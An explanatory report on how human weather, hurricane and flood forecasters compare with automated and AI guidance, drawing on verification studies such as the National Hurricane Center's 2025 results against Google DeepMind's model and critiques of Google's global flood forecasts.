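Most of the results so far are averages over a season or longer, and forecasters often object that the average misses the days that matter. Brooks's two imaginary forecasters showed that an average can undervalue someone who helps on the bad days. It can also hide someone who does harm on them. Suppose a town's guidance has an average temperature error of 2 degrees over a year, including three days of dangerous weather when it is 6 degrees out. Two forecasters edit it:

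| | Average error on 362 ordinary days | Average error on the three dangerous days | Average error for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 1.97 | 6 | 2.00 |
| Forecaster who gets the three days right | 2.00 | 2 | 2.00 |
| Forecaster who gets them wrong | 1.93 | 10 | 2.00 |

Neither forecaster's edits changed the average error for the year. The first forecaster made the forecasts for the 362 ordinary days worse by 0.03 degrees, which nobody would feel, and gave people a good forecast on the three dangerous days. The second slightly improved the forecasts for ordinary days but got the dangerous days badly wrong. Squaring the errors before averaging gives the dangerous days more weight, but their effect may still be too small to notice in the yearly figure.

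Scoring forecasts only on days when something extreme happened rewards exaggeration. If a service checked only the days that reached 45°C, a forecaster who predicted 45°C every day would look excellent. The Bureau instead uses a threshold-weighted score, which ignores errors when both the forecast and the observed temperature are below a high threshold, but penalises both missed heat and false alarms. With a threshold of 40°C, forecasting 25°C on a day that reaches 28°C has no effect on the score, while forecasting 43°C on a day that reaches only 36°C makes it worse.

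Australian forecasters believed that they improved the automated guidance in extreme heat. Loveday and colleagues compared the official and automated forecasts for the summer of 2019–20, known as Black Summer for its fires. The two were about equally accurate for maximum temperature when measured by ordinary squared error. For temperatures that each station would normally exceed only 3% of the time, the official short-range forecasts were about as accurate as automated forecasts issued a day later. The improvement was statistically significant one to three days ahead.

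This is the best evidence for editing forecasts of high-impact weather, because the benchmark was a corrected blend and the score didn't favour exaggeration. But it covers only one summer in one country, and the Bureau was due to replace that blend in 2024.

American evidence on unusual temperatures is weaker and more mixed. When the Weather Prediction Center's forecasters changed a MOS temperature forecast by 8°F (4.4°C) or more, they reduced the error by about 15% on average, compared with around 5% for small changes. They were evidently good at spotting some large errors. But the benchmark was again MOS from one model, and the averages leave out forecasts they should have changed but didn't.

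Baars and Mass likewise found that forecasters did best when temperatures were far from normal. In the earlier pilot, however, forecasters did worse than the four-model average on days when the temperature changed by 10°F or more from the day before, with an error of 3.64°F against 3.48°F. A large change doesn't always produce an unusual temperature, since a cold front can bring a sharp drop to a normal one. Temperatures can also stay far from normal while barely changing from one day to the next, as on the fourth day of a heat wave.

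In one episode in the American records, forecasters do seem to have avoided large errors in the automated guidance. In the summer half of 2007, a known fault in how the GFS handled heat from the ground probably caused unusually large errors in MOS forecasts of the next night's minimum temperature. Ruth and colleagues report that the local forecasts didn't appear to suffer. They don't say how the forecasters avoided the problem, but the case fits the argument for keeping someone who can tell when the guidance is wrong.

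For extreme rain, the forecasters again had no clear advantage over the best guidance. Novak and colleagues looked at falls of 3 inches (76 mm) or more in a day. One day ahead, the forecasters were significantly better than ECMWF's model in both 2011 and 2012, but about equal to the corrected ensemble blend. Three days ahead, they were not significantly better than any of the competitive guidance. All the scores were poor, so neither people nor software could reliably predict where such heavy rain would fall.

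Novak and colleagues thought it was premature to claim that human forecasters were better until they could beat the best statistically corrected guidance, but their comparison with that guidance covered only two years and two weather elements. They also pointed out that statistical corrections work best on errors that repeat, and that unusual weather provides few past examples on which to base them. The Weather Prediction Center had recently begun having its forecasters start from the best guidance and encouraging them to change it only when confidence was high. It was not yet known whether this would let them beat that guidance.

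Designers of automated forecasts also face a trade-off between accuracy on ordinary days and accuracy on dangerous ones. According to the National Weather Service's *NBM Webinar Notes* (2026), the latest version of the National Blend slightly overestimates light winds, which makes one of its overall error scores somewhat worse. The developers accepted this to get better forecasts of strong winds. A forecaster who made the same choice by hand would score worse on most of the tests described here.

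### Realistic winds with larger errors

Australian forecasters also edit winds to restore two effects that occur almost every day but that models and blends can blur. On a sunny coast, the land warms faster than the sea and draws in a sea breeze. Further inland, daytime heating stirs the lowest layer of air and brings faster winds down to the ground.

Short (2020) tested these edits on only the part of the wind that varies through the day. According to a summary of the study by CLEX, an Australian climate research centre, the edited forecasts generally had larger errors than unedited model output, both at individual stations and averaged over a city. They occasionally beat the Bureau's blend, which smoothed the daily cycle too much. When averaged over a state's whole coastline, they sometimes beat both the blend and the commonly used models.

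CLEX explains the larger errors with dice. Suppose you have to predict the roll of a die, and you do it by rolling another identical die. Your forecasts look exactly like the real thing, with as many ones and sixes, but they will be wrong by 1.94 on average. If you predict 3.6 every time, which no die can ever show, you'll be wrong by only 1.5. (CLEX gives 1.6 and 1.32, which are miscalculated, but the order is the same.)

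If a forecaster adds a sharp sea breeze at 2 pm and it arrives at 4 pm, the forecast is wrong twice, once for predicting a breeze at 2 and again for missing the one at 4. A smooth forecast with a bit of extra wind all afternoon scores better, but it's less useful to a sailor who wants to know whether there will be a sea breeze at all. Averaging over a long coastline improves the sharper forecast's score because early breezes in some places cancel out late ones in others.

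But realism doesn't justify every bad edit. Short also checked features such as the sea breeze's direction and the time of its peak. Around Brisbane, the official forecast, the blend and many of the models all had the wrong average direction, so the edit would have given sailors there a realistic sea breeze from the wrong direction.

### Tests since the arrival of AI models

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared the accuracy of edited forecasts of everyday temperature or rain with that of AI guidance or the current National Blend. The closest evidence is on hurricanes. Google DeepMind's model beat the official track forecasts at most lead times for a second year, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). *An Evaluation of Extreme Precipitation Forecasts at the Weather Prediction Center* (Stovern, Mahoney and colleagues,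 2026) updates the evidence on extreme rain forecasts, but it covers only 2012 to 2024, before ECMWF's AI model went into operation.

Recent work on AI forecasts mostly compares them with other automated forecasts. In *Post-processing improves accuracy of Artificial Intelligence weather forecasts*, Trotta, Johnson and colleagues (2025) applied the Bureau of Meteorology's usual statistical corrections to ECMWF's AI model and checked the results at 569 Australian stations from April to July 2024. The corrections improved the AI model about as much as they improved conventional models. Adding the AI model to a blend of two conventional forecasts made the blend significantly better overall for temperature, dew point and wind, even in situations where the AI model was not the most accurate of the three. The comparison did not include forecasts edited by people. Neither did the assessment of AICON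 described by Göcke and colleagues, in which German forecasters rated the model's own forecasts.

Forecasters would therefore have to beat better guidance than in any of the older tests. Routine edits would probably do no better against it than they did against the blends of 2004 or 2012. Extremes are harder to predict. AI models tend to smooth them, and the National Blend's developers say that blending "mutes signals of major events" by design, so forecasters may still have some large errors to correct.

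The effect of editing is also getting harder to measure in the United States, because forecasters change less of the blend than they used to, and the National Weather Service eventually wants it to be the main gridded forecast. When most of the official forecast is identical to the blend, the two will have almost the same average score, however good or bad the few remaining edits are.

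## Hurricane forecasts: official forecasts against AI models

Official hurricane forecasts have been publicly compared with those of a leading AI model, a comparison missing from the tests of everyday weather. The US National Hurricane Center, part of the National Weather Service, forecasts storms in the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific. In 2025 Google DeepMind's model predicted storms' tracks (the paths of their centres) more accurately than the Center's forecasters did at most lead times. For intensity, a storm's highest sustained wind, the forecasters did about as well as the model in the Atlantic and better in the Pacific.

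### How the Center makes a forecast

While a storm is active, the Center issues a forecast every six hours, giving the storm's position and wind speed at eight lead times from 12 hours to five days. Each forecast takes three hours to prepare, which limits the models a forecaster can use, as Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season*. Work on the forecast due at 15:00 UTC starts at 12:00, but the American GFS model doesn't finish its 12:00 run until about 16:00. The forecaster has to use an earlier run, which software shifts to fit the storm's observed position. If the 06:00 run placed the storm 30 km too far west at 12:00, the software moves the rest of the track east to match.

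No kind of model is best at everything. Cangialosi's slides *What the Models Do and What they Don’t Do* rate conventional global models as good for track but not for intensity, and regional hurricane models as good for intensity but not for track. AI models are good for both, but not for analysing the storm's surroundings. One of the Center's best consensus forecasts, HCCA, weights models by their past performance and corrects their biases.

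The forecaster chooses a track and a series of wind speeds and explains them in a written discussion. In July 2013, for example, the forecaster on duty for Tropical Storm Dorian wrote of a "feeling" that the storm would weaken less than some models predicted, because it would cross cooler water quickly. The forecaster therefore gave more weight to the slower models when setting the official track.

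The Center began using AI models in its operations in late June 2025. A DeepMind scientist told AFP that the company uses the same model for hurricanes and everyday weather (eNCA, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026). The model can produce 1,000 scenarios for each storm. A DeepMind paper published in *Nature* in August 2026 found that the model's three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

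### Why the comparison is fairer than most

The National Hurricane Center's records avoid several problems of the older temperature and rain tests. Its *Forecast Verification* page lists the errors of individual official forecasts back to 1970. After each storm, analysts reconstruct its "best track" from the available observations, and the Center measures both the official forecast and the model guidance against it. The Center compares the two on the same storms, starting times and lead times, and uses only versions of the models that forecasters could have had in time. If the Center issues a special update between regular forecasts, the original forecast still counts.

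The remaining differences in timing mostly favour the forecaster, who can use observations that arrive during the three hours of preparation, while DeepMind's entry is an earlier run shifted to fit the storm's current position. The best track is a smoothed path, which can differ from the storm's true position by 8 to 16 km or more. That difference matters for a 12-hour forecast with an average error of 37 km, but hardly at all for a five-day forecast with an error of 300 km.

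Forecasters can see the guidance before they choose a track, but in 2025 they could not reliably copy the best model. Output from some AI models did not always arrive in time, and nobody knew beforehand which model would turn out best.

### Track errors before and after DeepMind

The Center's forecasts were already very accurate when the AI models arrived. Cangialosi and Martinez (2025), in *Forecast Verification Report 2024 Hurricane Season*, reported record accuracy for Atlantic tracks at every lead time. Errors one to three days ahead had fallen by about 75% over two decades, which Cangialosi attributes mainly to advances in science and technology. From 2023 to 2025, official Atlantic tracks were slightly more accurate than those of the best conventional model, ECMWF's, and about as accurate as the best consensus aids, which blend several models. Forecasters had also roughly tied with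 a good blend in many of the tests of temperature and rain.

DeepMind's model did better than that. These are the average track errors for 2025, in kilometres:

| Lead time | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: DeepMind | Atlantic: HCCA | Eastern Pacific: official | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind | Eastern Pacific: HCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 58 | 49 | 58 | 51 | 51 | 49 |
| 2 days | 91 | 77 | 97 | 76 | 72 | 80 |
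| 3 days | 151 | 123 | 162 | 97 | 84 | 106 |
| 4 days | 211 | 207 | 219 | 144 | 105 | 151 |
| 5 days | 312 | 321 | 301 | 207 | 162 | 225 |

In the Atlantic, DeepMind's errors one to three days ahead were 15–18% smaller than the Center's. Cangialosi and colleagues write that DeepMind "slightly outperformed" the Center up to three days ahead, but the gap is large for forecasters who had just set records. In the Pacific, DeepMind's advantage grew with lead time and reached 27% at four days. The added value of the official three-day Atlantic track forecast is +7% against HCCA and −22% against DeepMind, so the choice of benchmark matters as much here as it did for temperature.

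One season is a small sample. The Atlantic figures come from 103 forecasts at three days and 59 at five, many of them made six hours apart for the same storm. The comparison also leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five Pacific storms, because DeepMind's model was not yet available. The official forecast's small lead at five days in the Atlantic therefore means little. DeepMind's lead is more convincing because it appeared in both oceans. ECMWF's AI model also beat the official tracks that year, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), which further supports the result.

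Four days before Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025, the National Hurricane Center predicted a major hurricane over the west of the island, and its track forecast was off by only about 20 km. NOAA reports that official track forecasts for Melissa were more accurate than those of nearly all the models, while DeepMind's were comparable or slightly better.

DeepMind kept its lead in 2026. Up to 6 September, its five-day track errors were as much as 30% smaller than the official ones, and its intensity errors were about the same. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, compiled these figures, and Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist at the Miami television station Local 10, published them. They probably depend heavily on Pacific storms, because the Atlantic had no hurricane until October. DeepMind's large lead at four and five days in 2025 was also in the Pacific,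 so its longer-range advantage over forecasters in the Atlantic is less certain.

### Hurricane Isaias

For Isaias, that first Atlantic hurricane, conventional models mostly forecast a weaker, slower storm heading for Louisiana or Mississippi, while AI models forecast a stronger, faster one heading for Alabama or the Florida Panhandle. Isaias came ashore near Destin, in the Panhandle, on the evening of 9 October, with winds of 105 mph (169 km/h).

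*New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) describes a preliminary comparison by HurriLab, a weather technology company. Three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours and came closest to the correct location. The conventional American and European ensembles put landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late. HurriLab's founder, Wallace Hogsett, had led the introduction of AI models at the Center and so had an interest in their success, but a subtle choice of scoring method would not account for errors that large.

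The official track fell between the two groups. On the morning of 7 October, about two and a half days before landfall, forecasters moved it east but left it west of the DeepMind and HCCA tracks, according to EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026). That night they were still giving extra weight to those two models. HurriLab compared ensembles with one another, so its results don't show how much accuracy the official track lost through this compromise.

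### Weighting the models

A compromise between models usually works well because they tend to make different errors. If one model puts landfall 60 km too far east and another 60 km too far west, their average is exactly right. But if one model is 20 km too far east and three others are all 100 km too far west, the average is 70 km too far west, and the first model alone would have been more accurate. It is hard to know beforehand whether the average or a single model will be closer.

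In 2025 forecasters weighted the guidance slightly better than the formulas did. Official tracks beat HCCA one to four days ahead in the Atlantic, and all the consensus aids two to five days ahead in the Pacific. Forecasters may have beaten the aids partly because they could look at DeepMind's model, which was very good but which the 2025 aids left out. The Center added it to some of its consensus aids only in 2026. Forecasters still gave the model too little weight, since copying its track would have produced smaller errors on average.

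Their caution was understandable in the first season, because new models usually take years to refine and Cangialosi's slides show that the best model often changes from one season to the next. Hogsett, while still at the Center, offered another defence in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, arguing that over many storms the official forecast is more skilful than any single model. His claim fits the three-year record of conventional models, but DeepMind's track results for 2025 contradict it.

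Forecasters also can't easily tell when to distrust DeepMind's model. They can check whether a conventional model has misjudged the winds steering the storm, and give its track less weight if it has, but with AI models they have less to check. In Meszaros (2026), *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, Lowry and the hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy both say they don't know why the model gets forecasts right. Conventional models therefore remain useful for understanding a storm even when their tracks are less accurate, but that understanding has not yet made the official track as accurate as DeepMind's.

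### Changes in intensity

The case for the forecasters is stronger on intensity. These are the average wind errors for 2025, in knots (1 knot is 1.85 km/h):

| Lead time | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: DeepMind | Atlantic: HCCA | Eastern Pacific: official | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind | Eastern Pacific: HCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 9.3 | 9.4 | 9.2 | 7.9 | 8.6 | 7.2 |
| 2 days | 13.1 | 12.3 | 14.9 | 10.3 | 11.5 | 10.6 |
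| 3 days | 14.6 | 14.6 | 17.7 | 10.5 | 12.9 | 11.3 |
| 4 days | 17.2 | 17.3 | 19.5 | 14.5 | 15.9 | 14.6 |
| 5 days | 20.4 | 21.9 | 21.3 | 14.2 | 16.7 | 14.1 |

In the Pacific, the official forecast was more accurate than DeepMind's at every lead time. HCCA was nearly as accurate as the official forecast there, but less accurate in the Atlantic at lead times beyond one day. In 2026, however, HCCA had the best intensity forecasts up to early September. The Center's director, Michael Brennan, told NPR that the official forecast for Isaias, which blended several models, predicted intensity better than DeepMind's did.

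The most dangerous forecast errors occur during rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in 24 hours. From 2023 to 2025, official forecasts caught a larger share of these episodes than the models did in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. They also had a higher critical success index, so they didn't catch more just by raising more false alarms. When forecasters expected rapid intensification or it was under way, their Atlantic wind errors were smaller than the models' at nearly every lead time. In the Pacific, some consensus aids and regional models did better beyond 36 hours, but there were few cases. DeepMind's model was available for only one of the three seasons, so this is mostly a comparison with older guidance. Forecasters also badly underestimated how quickly Hurricane Erick would strengthen before it hit southern Mexico in June 2025.

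Dan Brown, the Center's operations chief, told AFP that an algorithm doesn't analyze live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure. That could explain the forecasters' success, since a storm's structure affects how fast it strengthens. Official track forecasts are also more accurate when US coastal watches or warnings are in effect, which Cangialosi and colleagues attribute to extra observations such as those from aircraft. But these observations also go into the models, so the greater accuracy doesn't show how much forecasters add by interpreting them.

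### A test of the forecasters' discussions

In *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions for tropical cyclone intensity prediction* (November 2026), Azizi, Tam and colleagues examined whether forecasters' written discussions contain useful information that a standard set of numbers lacks. They collected data on 637 storms from 2002 to 2023, trained neural networks to predict how a storm's wind would change, and tested them on the storms from 2022 and 2023. One version used 13 numbers describing the storm and its surroundings, such as its current wind and the humidity. Another also used the text of the discussion.

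The discussions contained useful information, since adding their text reduced the average 24-hour wind error by 10%, from 9.89 to 8.90 knots. When Azizi and colleagues repeatedly resampled whole storms to allow for chance, the likely improvement ranged from 0.32 to 1.70 knots.

The discussions may have improved the prediction for reasons other than human judgement, though. The Center issued them at least three hours after the time of the other data, so they could include newer observations. Forecasters had also seen satellite images, aircraft reports and many models that the 13 numbers don't cover. A discussion could have improved the prediction just by reporting an aircraft's latest wind measurement.

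The text could also reveal the official forecast. Azizi and colleagues removed the table of forecast winds from nearly all the discussions, but a sentence predicting a hurricane by the next day would remain. In versions of the network that used only the text, hiding the numbers made little difference, but removing sentences with words about intensity, such as "weaken", took away most of the network's ability to explain how storms' winds changed. The network may therefore have relied partly on the forecasters' own predictions.

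They also looked for phrases that mark an opinion, such as "I think". Too few discussions contained such phrases to measure their effect separately, but the text still helped without them. A better test would give the network all the observations and guidance available when the forecaster wrote the discussion and see whether the text still helped.

On 1,077 matched forecasts, the official forecast had an average error of 7.68 knots, compared with 9.02 knots for the network with the text. The network was therefore no substitute for the official forecast, but the comparison left out consensus aids such as HCCA, which are much harder to beat.

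### Keeping the forecast steady

The Center knowingly accepts some of the official track's extra error to keep the track steady between forecasts. Brown told AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next. Forecasters usually move the official track gradually, because an evacuation is hard to plan around a landfall point that changes every six hours.

Suppose a new model run moves the predicted landfall 200 km east, and the forecaster moves the official track only 100 km east. If the new run is correct, the official landfall forecast will be wrong by 100 km until the next update. But if the next run moves landfall back to its earlier position, the public will have seen a false shift of 100 km rather than 200 km.

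At lead times of around four and five days, the Center's track forecasts from 2023 to 2025 were steadier than those of the main conventional models and HCCA, meaning they changed less from one forecast to the next. They were also more accurate. Another consensus aid was about as accurate as the Center but less steady. This contrasts with the Australian finding that the consensus was often steadier than the official forecast.

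DeepMind's model had the smallest overall track errors for Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii's westernmost islands in September 2026. But its forecasts of the storm's closest approach to Hawaii shifted back and forth, while the official ones moved steadily east. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner, though this is one expert's opinion about a single storm.

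Keeping the track steady doesn't in itself require a person, since software could also move it only halfway towards each new run. A forecaster is useful if they can tell a real shift from a temporary jump and react quickly to the real ones. During Isaias, the AI models' shift east was real, and the official track was slower to follow because it moved gradually.

### From a track to a warning

Even with a perfect track forecast, the Center would still have much of its work to do. People on the coast also need to know how far the damaging winds will extend, how high the sea will rise and when to act. In his slides, Cangialosi shows a DeepMind track forecast for Melissa and asks whether it gives enough information to make decisions.

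From 2023 to 2025, forecasters predicted storm size, measured by how far strong winds extend from the centre, more skilfully than the consensus of models in both oceans. This is some of the clearest evidence that forecasters improve on a blend of models, although observations of storm size are often too sparse for a thorough check. The consensus was a conventional one, so the comparison doesn't show whether forecasters would beat DeepMind's model.

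The Center also draws a cone around the official track to show where the storm's centre may go. It sizes the cone to contain two-thirds of its track errors from the previous five years, so all storms in the same ocean get the same size of cone for the whole season, even if some are harder to predict. DeepMind's 1,000 scenarios could show when a particular storm is unusually hard to predict. People would still have to decide how to present that uncertainty and what level of risk justifies a warning.

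Isaias shows why deciding to issue a watch is separate from choosing the most likely track. On the morning of 7 October, the official track was still too far west, but forecasters issued wind and storm surge watches because some of the guidance showed a faster, stronger storm further east. The Center's verification report for 2025 compares track and intensity errors with and without watches and warnings in effect, but it doesn't score the decisions to issue them. Other sources are needed to show whether such decisions and explanations help emergency managers.

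## River and flood forecasts: forecasters against machine learning

Two recent American studies compared official river forecasts with machine learning, and their results differ at longer lead times. In California and Nevada, the forecasters did better, and their advantage grew with lead time. In a University of Minnesota study, forecasters did better for the first 12 to 18 hours, but a neural network did better after that.

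### Two comparisons with official forecasts

Researchers have often tested machine learning against historical simulations or simplified models, which lack the corrections that hydrologists make during a real flood. *The Value of Forecasters-in-the-Loop in Real-Time Flood Forecasting* (Tran, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead tests it against official forecasts from the California Nevada River Forecast Center. Owen reports in Eos that the comparison covered river-level forecasts at 50 places from 2012 to 2022, at lead times from one hour to four days.

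Tran and colleagues gave the machine-learning models a large advantage by supplying the weather that actually occurred over the forecast period, while the centre's hydrologists had to rely on biased weather forecasts. The hydrologists' system still did better, both overall and at flood alerts. Tran and colleagues credit the forecasters' expertise with keeping the river forecasts reliable when the rainfall forecast was wrong.

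McEachran, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge‐Guided Machine Learning for Operational Flood Forecasting*, tested their own neural network against official National Weather Service flood forecasts. According to an earlier version of the study, *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning for Interpretable Operational Flood Forecasting*, both used the same imperfect rainfall forecast, and the changeover came at 18 hours. One motive for the work was that hydrologists' manual corrections are laborious and hard to scale up in an emergency, according to the University of Minnesota's *AI model could revolutionize flood forecasting* (2026).

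The network automates much of what a hydrologist does when correcting a model's soil moisture. *Hierarchically Disentangled Recurrent Network for Factorizing System Dynamics of Multi-scale Systems* (Ghosh, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that takes in six months of rainfall, temperature and river flow in six-hour steps. Its three linked parts are LSTMs, neural networks that carry a memory from one step to the next. One part tracks fast changes, such as storm runoff, and the other two track slower ones, such as soil getting wetter over weeks or snow building up over months. The network combines their outputs into an estimate of the river basin's current state, then uses that estimate and the weather forecast to predict the next seven days of flow.

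### Why the results differ

The rainfall data can't easily explain the disagreement. In California, machine learning had better rainfall information than the forecasters and still performed worse, and with equal information the gap would probably have been wider.

The choice of network could explain a good deal. Ghosh and colleagues tested several on 14 rivers in the area of the North Central River Forecast Center, in the upper Midwest, mostly from 2012 to 2019. They used the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, a standard score for river models:

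efficiency = 1 − (sum of squared errors ÷ sum of squared differences between the observed flow and its average)

A perfect forecast scores 1, and forecasting the river's average flow every time scores 0. The average scores were:

| Model | Uses recent river flow? | Average efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| National Weather Service river model, without a forecaster's corrections | No | 0.53 |
| TiDE, a general-purpose forecasting network | Yes | 0.45 |
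| Basic LSTM | No | 0.62 |
| LSTM with recent flow | Yes | 0.73 |
| The Minnesota network | Yes | 0.79 |

TiDE performed worse than the conventional model, while the Minnesota network performed better. Results also varied between rivers. The basic LSTM scored higher than the conventional model on eight rivers, lower on five and the same on one. At one site it scored 0.14, against 0.60 for the conventional model and 0.64 for the Minnesota network. A result for one machine-learning model on one set of rivers therefore may not apply to other models or rivers.

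The networks may also have differed in how they used the latest gauge reading. That reading is an excellent guide to the river's level in an hour but a poor one three days ahead, so a network that depends heavily on it will be accurate at the shortest lead times and then get worse quickly. Owen describes this pattern in the Californian models. The Minnesota network tracks slower changes in soil and snow, which should help it at longer lead times. Ghosh and colleagues found that its advantage over the LSTM with recent flow was largest in drier and colder basins, where tracking those changes matters most.

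The Californian forecasters may also have had an advantage below dams, because they get release plans that a network given only weather and past flow would not have. If many of the 50 places were below dams, this would help explain why the forecasters' advantage grew at longer lead times. Comparing the results for rivers with and without dams would test this.

Accounts of the Californian study differ on the shortest lead times. Tran and colleagues write in their abstract that the forecasters' system did consistently better "across lead times up to 96 hr", and PreventionWeb's *The value of forecasters-in-the-loop in real-time flood forecasting* reports that it did better at every lead time tested. Owen writes that machine learning could do better at very short lead times. These accounts are compatible if the forecasters did better on average but some models beat them in the first few hours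 at some places. Such an advantage would matter more on a small stream that can flood within hours than on a large, slow river, where repeating the latest gauge reading is often nearly as good.

The usefulness of the Minnesota result also depends on the river's size and speed. A network that is better after 18 hours could give a town more time to build up its levees if the river takes four days to crest, but the forecaster would be better for the whole flood on a stream that rises and falls within 18 hours. The University of Minnesota announced that the new method was more accurate than those used across the United States, without mentioning the forecasters' better results in the first hours. But it acknowledged that traditional tools still outperform models that use machine learning alone, which is closer to the Californian result.

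### Separating the forecaster from the model

Both studies show which complete system did better, but not how much the forecaster contributed. The official forecast and the machine-learning forecast come from different models and use different information, and only the official one includes a person's corrections. If the official forecast of a flood's peak is 20 cm closer to the observed level, its conventional model may suit that river better. The forecaster may also have learned of a dam release by phone, which someone could also have entered into an automated system. Or the forecaster may have correctly judged that the soil was drier than the model's estimate.

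A direct test would run the same river model with and without the forecaster's changes, using the same rainfall and gauge data, and score both forecasts. The unedited version would have to run separately every day from its own soil and snow values. American hydrologists save their corrected values for the next run, so an unedited forecast that started from those would include the previous day's corrections.

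As with weather forecasts, the official forecast should be compared mainly with the best automated forecast, so the test would also need a third version in which software makes the corrections. Suppose the average error in river level is 50 cm with no corrections, 36 cm with automatic corrections and 34 cm in the official forecast. The official forecast's error is 32% smaller than the uncorrected model's, but only 6% smaller than the error with automatic corrections. If all three versions included the same dam releases, the comparison with automatic corrections would measure the forecaster's judgement separately from the value of the phone call.

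The Minnesota papers give indirect evidence that forecasters' corrections may help a lot at short lead times. Without a forecaster, the National Weather Service's river model did much worse than the Minnesota network on the 14 rivers, yet forecasters working with a physics-based model beat the network for the first 12 to 18 hours. However, the river model's score of 0.53 came from a run that didn't use recent river flows. Some of the improvement may have come just from matching the forecast to the current gauge reading, which software can do.

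The French power company CNR, which runs the hydroelectric dams on the Rhône, has come closer to the direct test. Its forecasters compare several weather forecasts, choose the rainfall they consider most likely, and then adjust the output of the river models. On 18 January 2018, for example, one model predicted a peak on the Arve, a tributary of the Rhône, larger than a once-in-five-years flood. The forecaster knew this model tended to overestimate flows in similar conditions, so he or she forecast a lower peak.

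*Apport de l'expertise dans la prévision hydro-météorologique opérationnelle* (2019) evaluates how much such changes improved CNR's forecasts of a flood on 4 January 2018 and several others. The scores included the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency and the errors in total water volume and peak flow. The article, which comes from CNR itself, concludes that expertise undeniably improves single-value forecasts.

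This comparison is better evidence of what forecasters contribute than either American one, because it starts from the company's own model output. But CNR's forecasters change both the rainfall and the river forecast, so a gain in the final forecast doesn't show which change helped. Testing only cases in which the river flooded can also favor exaggerated forecasts, as it does with extreme heat. A fairer test would include every forecast that CNR's forecasters changed.

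CNR was less sure that its forecasters would still improve the results once it moved to probabilistic forecasts. Forecasters can easily replace one river flow with another, but changing a whole range of possible flows is harder. In CNR's tool for forecasts up to 14 days ahead, a forecaster can move the middle of 51 scenarios up or down, but the spread around it stays the same. Suppose the scenarios run from 800 to 1,600 cubic metres per second, mainly because nobody knows how much water an upstream dam will release. If the dam's operator then confirms a small release, the range should become lower and narrower, but the forecaster can only lower it. Manual changes can also interfere with the statistical corrections CNR applies to these forecasts.

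Another way to study forecasters' judgement is to turn it into explicit rules. *Community HydroAgent* describes a system that uses large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to do this for floods on the South Yamhill River in Oregon. The system compares the current rain, soil wetness and river level with those in past floods, and estimates a likely range for the flood's peak and volume. It uses this range to choose settings for a river model from a set that its designers prepared for different types of flood. The river model then makes the forecast, which people review before any warning goes out. In tests, the observed peaks and volumes fell within the estimated ranges, and the chosen settings improved the simulation of several floods. These results come from a single river basin, but because the rules are explicit, researchers can rerun them on past floods.

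### Google's global flood system

Many places have no hydrologist to correct the forecast. Google's automated system publishes real-time forecasts for more than 80 countries, and in 2024 the company's researchers reported that it could reliably predict extreme floods even on rivers without gauges. Li, Razavi and colleagues (2026) re-scored the system's output at 5,065 gauges and disputed this claim in *When are AI models ready for deployment?*

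The dispute is mostly about what counts as a correct flood forecast. Google's researchers calculated one flood threshold from the model's past flows and another from the observed flows. They counted a hit if the model passed its threshold within two days of the river passing its own. Li and colleagues applied the observed threshold to both and required the model and the river to pass it on the same day. They scored the model's estimates of the current day's flow, so the results don't include the extra errors of forecasting ahead. These are their results for floods that occur on average once in 10, 50 and 100 years:

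| Size of flood | Missed, Google's rules | False alarms, Google's rules | Missed, stricter rules | False alarms, stricter rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-year | 66% | 68% | 94% | 93% |
| 50-year | 79% | 79% | 95% | 98% |
| 100-year | 86% | 83% | 94% | 99% |

By the stricter rules, only about one in a hundred of its alarms for a 100-year flood was correct.

The stricter rules are too harsh for some purposes. France's automatic flash-flood service also uses the model's own thresholds, to allow for the model's consistent errors. But separate thresholds would not help a dam operator who needs to know the actual flow. Under the same-day rule, a tiny timing error can count as both a miss and a false alarm if the river passes the threshold just before midnight and the model does so just after. Google's two-day window can be too lenient, because an estimate of today's flow can count as correct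 even if the flood came two days ago, when a warning might have helped.

Even under Google's own rules, the system missed two-thirds of 10-year floods, and about two-thirds of its alarms for them were false. This is more convincing evidence against the claim of reliability than the figures of over 90%, because it doesn't depend on the stricter rules. The results for 100-year floods are less certain, since only about 260 of the rivers had recorded one. Some false alarms may have been useful, since people still need a warning if the model predicts a 100-year flood and a 20-year flood follows. Li and colleagues answer that emergency services need to know the size of the flood to decide whom to evacuate and where to send help.

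Google's model still did better than the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS) under both ways of setting the thresholds. Li and colleagues argue that beating GloFAS isn't enough, because many countries have local or regional models that do better. Two of the eight authors work for provincial forecasting services in Canada, so they know such models well but also have a professional interest in them. The study didn't compare Google's system with human forecasters. In a country with no local flood forecasts, even a weak global system might be better than nothing if people keep trusting its warnings after several false alarms.

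Google's researchers commented on a draft of the critique but don't appear to have published a direct reply. In April 2026 they described a new version of the system in *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* (Cohen, Amira and colleagues, 2026), which tested it on 1,223 rivers. On rivers with gauge records for training, its six-day-ahead forecasts were about as good as the old version's estimates of the current day's flow, as measured by Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency. On rivers without such records, the gain was only one day. The new version was trained on data from many more gauges and also uses forecasts from GraphCast, Google DeepMind's AI weather model.

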